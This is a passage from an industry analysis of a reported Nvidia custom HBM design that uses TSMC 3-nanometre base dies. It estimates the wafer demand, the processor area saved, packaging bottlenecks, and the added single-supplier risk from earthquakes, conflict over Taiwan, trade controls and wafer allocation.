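At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer, this is about 150,000 to 220,000 wafers a month. The table uses 160,000, near the lower end. Each row changes only the assumption named, except the last, which combines three of these changes.

| Case | Wafers per month | Share of 160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million stacks, 121 mm² die, 80% good dies | 16,000 | 10% |
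| 8 million stacks | 1,600 | 1% |
| 40 million stacks | 8,000 | 5% |
| 150 mm² die | 20,000 | 12% |
| 90% good dies | 14,200 | 9% |
| One stack in four fails during assembly | 21,400 | 13% |
| Same DRAM in eight-die instead of twelve-die stacks | 24,000 | 15% |
| Larger die, failed stacks and eight-die stacks together | 40,000 | 25% |

Whether TSMC can supply the base dies depends mostly on the number of stacks. TSMC could probably find wafers for a few XPU programmes, even in a shortage. If Nvidia moved its main GPUs to NVHBM, the base dies would need a substantial share of the process's total capacity.

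Most of the existing 160,000 wafers already have buyers, so the growth in output may be a better comparison. On the July call, another analyst recalled a TSMC chart showing combined 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre capacity growing by about 25% a year, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher. At 25%, monthly output would rise from 160,000 wafers to 200,000 in a year. Base dies for 80 million stacks would take up 40% of that increase, and those for 8 million would take up 4%.

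Some of this demand might reach TSMC without NVHBM. SK Hynix was reportedly considering the 3-nanometre process for its standard HBM4E. If it chose that process anyway and supplied 39% of the stacks, in line with UBS's forecast of its market share, NVHBM would add about 117,000 wafers a year instead of 192,000.

### The processor area that NVHBM frees

According to Yogananda and Li, NVHBM saves up to 135 square millimetres of processor area for eight stacks. The eight base dies, at 121 square millimetres each, need 968 square millimetres, so by area alone the saving offsets up to about 14% of the new demand.

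The offset could be larger when measured in wafers. Big chips waste more space at a wafer's edge and are more likely to contain a defect, so reducing their area cuts the number of wafers needed by a larger percentage. Suppose customers want 10 million processors a year, each with eight stacks and one 800-square-millimetre die made on the 3-nanometre process, and 60% of these dies work. Cutting the die to 665 square millimetres raises the number per wafer from about 65 to 80. At the same defect rate, the share that work rises to about 65%.

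| Design | Processor wafers per year | 3nm base-die wafers per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HBM, base dies on older processes | 256,000 | 0 | 256,000 |
| NVHBM with a smaller processor | 191,000 | 192,000 | 383,000 |
| NVHBM with the freed area used for more circuits | 256,000 | 192,000 | 448,000 |

The smaller processor offsets about a third of the wafers that the base dies need, but the total is still 50% higher than with standard HBM. Nvidia promotes the last option, which raises the total by 75% and lets each processor do more work. A company with a fixed allocation of 3-nanometre wafers might have to build fewer processors, so these increases matter more to it than NVHBM's share of TSMC's total output.

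The trade-off is milder for a processor with two large dies and the same eight stacks, because the base dies would be a smaller part of the total. If the processor uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, it would no longer compete with the base dies for the same wafers, but shrinking it would not relieve the 3-nanometre shortage.

### Packaging may run out first

A finished accelerator needs processor dies, memory stacks and CoWoS packaging capacity. The scarcest of these limits how many accelerators a company can sell. Sean says the difficult parts of HBM are the base-die wafer and the design work for custom versions. But in July, Wei said a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

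Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that more than 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packages already work, so eliminating faults would raise output from existing lines by only about 2%. Larger increases have to come from more equipment. TSMC plans to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and related work. Wei said testing machines were also scarce.

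NVHBM would do little to relieve this shortage, because packagers would still have to mount the same number of stacks. If designers use the freed edge to attach more stacks, each package will be larger or more crowded and will need more base dies.

Intel's EMIB packaging could help. Wei welcomed it because customers who package chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. But if packaging becomes easier to get, customers can use more processor wafers, which would increase competition for the 3-nanometre process. A company that has secured CoWoS capacity for 2028 could still be short of base dies.

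### The steps that depend on TSMC

TSMC already handles several stages of making an Nvidia accelerator with HBM4. The reported plan for NVHBM would change two of those stages completely and move a third to a newer process.

| Step | Standard HBM4 | NVHBM, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC | TSMC |
| Base dies for SK Hynix | TSMC, 12nm | TSMC, 3nm |
| Base dies for Micron | Micron | TSMC |
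| Base dies for Samsung | Samsung | TSMC |
| Core dies | Each memory maker | Each memory maker |
| Stack assembly | Each memory maker | Each memory maker |
| Mounting stacks beside the processor | TSMC | TSMC |

Micron had already chosen TSMC for standard HBM4E, so Nvidia's request would make the biggest difference at Samsung. Without the request, Samsung, a large supplier, could still provide current-generation HBM without a TSMC base die.

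TSMC could eventually stack the DRAM too. 陳 argues that TSMC's bonding technology is moving in that direction, which would threaten SK Hynix's control of assembly. Under the current plan, according to the October reports, the memory makers would still do the stacking.

### Three suppliers with one source of base dies

Having several suppliers protects a customer when their problems are independent. Suppose each memory maker has a 5% chance in a given year of an interruption that stops its HBM production for months. If each also makes its own base dies, the chance that all three stop in the same year is:

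0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000

Now suppose all three buy base dies from one foundry, which has a 2% chance of a similar interruption. Supply stops if the foundry fails, or if the foundry works but all three memory makers fail:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201, or about one in 50

Total loss of supply becomes about 160 times more likely, even though the foundry in this example is more reliable than any of the memory makers. Approving a fourth memory maker would hardly help, because the chance of losing all supply cannot fall below the foundry's 2%. Having three makers would still protect Nvidia if one of them had a problem with its DRAM or assembly. A fault in the shared design would also affect all three, whichever foundry made the dies.

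A stockpile of base dies could cover a short interruption. At 80 million stacks a year, three months' supply would be 20 million dies, or about 48,000 wafers at the yield assumed above. The dies would cost $1.6 billion at the $80 price assumed earlier, which Nvidia can afford. But TSMC would have to make those wafers, equal to 30% of its estimated monthly 3-nanometre output, while other customers were waiting.

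### Earthquakes, conflict, trade controls and allocation

Taiwan sits on an active tectonic plate boundary. An earthquake can ruin wafers inside the machines even if it leaves the building intact. After the strong earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had most of its equipment running again within a day. But a foundry that loses partly finished wafers has to start over with new ones, and advanced chips take months to make. Two of the four new 3-nanometre plants are in Tainan, so a severe earthquake there could affect both. Power supply is another shared risk. When asked in January about power as a limit on expansion, TSMC's management called Taiwan's power supply its first concern, according to StatementDog's summary.

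A conflict over Taiwan could last much longer. China claims the island and has not ruled out force. A blockade could stop supply without damaging any plant, because base dies have to leave Taiwan for the memory makers' factories and the finished stacks have to return for CoWoS packaging. Samsung can make complete stacks without Taiwan by using base dies from its own foundry, but during a blockade those stacks would be useful only to customers who get their processors and packaging outside Taiwan. Samsung could not make NVHBM stacks without Taiwan unless TSMC made the base dies at one of its foreign plants.

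Trade controls could interrupt the same journey. The United States has restricted exports of both AI processors and HBM to China. A Samsung stack with Samsung's own base die crosses a border once, on its way to packaging in Taiwan. Making the base die in Taiwan would add an earlier crossing, when the wafer is shipped to Samsung. SK Hynix already works this way for HBM4, so the route is practical, but a new tariff or licence requirement on either leg would then affect Samsung too. Such a measure could also apply differently to bare logic wafers and finished memory.

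A shortage at TSMC is more likely than any of these events, because one already exists. Its effects would depend on who orders the base dies. If the three memory makers order them, they would be smaller buyers competing for 3-nanometre wafers with TSMC's largest customers, including Nvidia. If Nvidia orders them, it would have more bargaining power, but other companies' XPUs would depend on how Nvidia divides the dies.

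For example, suppose Nvidia needs 40 million base dies for its GPUs and its customers need another 40 million for their XPUs, but TSMC can make only 60 million. An equal split would give each group 30 million. If Nvidia filled its own orders first, the XPU makers would get 20 million, half of what they needed. Even if they ordered DRAM from all three memory makers, they couldn't finish the rest of their chips.

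### Alternatives to TSMC's plants in Taiwan

Customers that have not committed to Nvidia's link can still choose standard HBM. But standard HBM4E also depends partly on TSMC, because SK Hynix and Micron plan to use TSMC base dies for it. If those dies stopped arriving, Samsung would be the only large source left, and it has already sold its 2027 output. Customers could also use older HBM with base dies made on the memory makers' own lines, but it is slower.

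Business Standard describes a fallback in which Samsung makes NVHBM base dies itself. This would address a wafer shortage at TSMC and, if Samsung made the dies in South Korea, most of the risks specific to Taiwan. But it would help only if Nvidia had approved a Samsung version before the shortage began.

Samsung's foundry would also need spare capacity for the work. In July it already had overflow orders and was in talks with Broadcom, according to Chen's analysis of Samsung's earnings call. The October reports do not specify whether Samsung would make base dies only for its own stacks or also for SK Hynix and Micron. If it supplied only itself, the other two would still depend on TSMC.

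TSMC's plants outside Taiwan are another partial solution. The second Arizona plant could be making 3-nanometre wafers by the time the first NVHBM orders arrive, and the plant in Japan could follow in 2028. TSMC has raised its total planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, including advanced packaging, and is considering building in Texas too. It has also discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is planning, but insists on running any such plant itself.

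These plants would reduce the danger from an earthquake or a blockade, but not from a fault in TSMC's process or a decision by TSMC to favour another customer. Most of the company's capacity will stay in Taiwan for years. It is building 13 plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, and in January it still described Taiwan as its main production base. Foreign plants cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years, so customers may pay more for wafers made abroad.

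A base die made in Arizona would still have to be shipped to a memory maker for stacking, often in South Korea, and then to a packaging plant. If that plant were in Taiwan, a blockade would still cut off the supply of finished accelerators. Nvidia could avoid this only if its processor dies, base dies and packaging all came from outside Taiwan.

The strongest reply to concerns about concentration is that Nvidia's main processors need TSMC anyway. If a disaster stopped all of TSMC's production, independent memory would be of little use to Nvidia, which would have no new processors to attach it to. With either type of memory, Nvidia's chance of being unable to make any accelerators would be about 2%, if we again use the 2% figure for TSMC and assume that any event that stopped the base dies would also stop the processors.

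But many interruptions affect only one plant or one process. If Nvidia's processors and its base dies came from different TSMC plants, each with an independent 2% chance of a long stoppage, the chance of losing at least one would be:

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04, or 4%

In that case, the shared base die would double Nvidia's risk. The change would be bigger for a company that had Samsung or Intel make and package its XPU. It could avoid TSMC altogether by using standard HBM from Samsung, but with NVHBM as reported, it would need TSMC's base die to build its accelerator.
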